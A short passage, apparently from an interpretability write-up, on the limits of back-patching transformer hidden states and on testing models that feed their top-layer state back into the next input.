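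A failed back-patch is even harder to interpret, because the state may contain all the information the lower layers need, but in a form that only higher layers can use.

Back-patching also cannot show that information flows from high layers to low ones in normal use, because a standard transformer has no such route except through the tokens it samples. A model that feeds its top-layer state into the next input has part of this route. Replacing that state would test a connection the model uses whenever it generates text.
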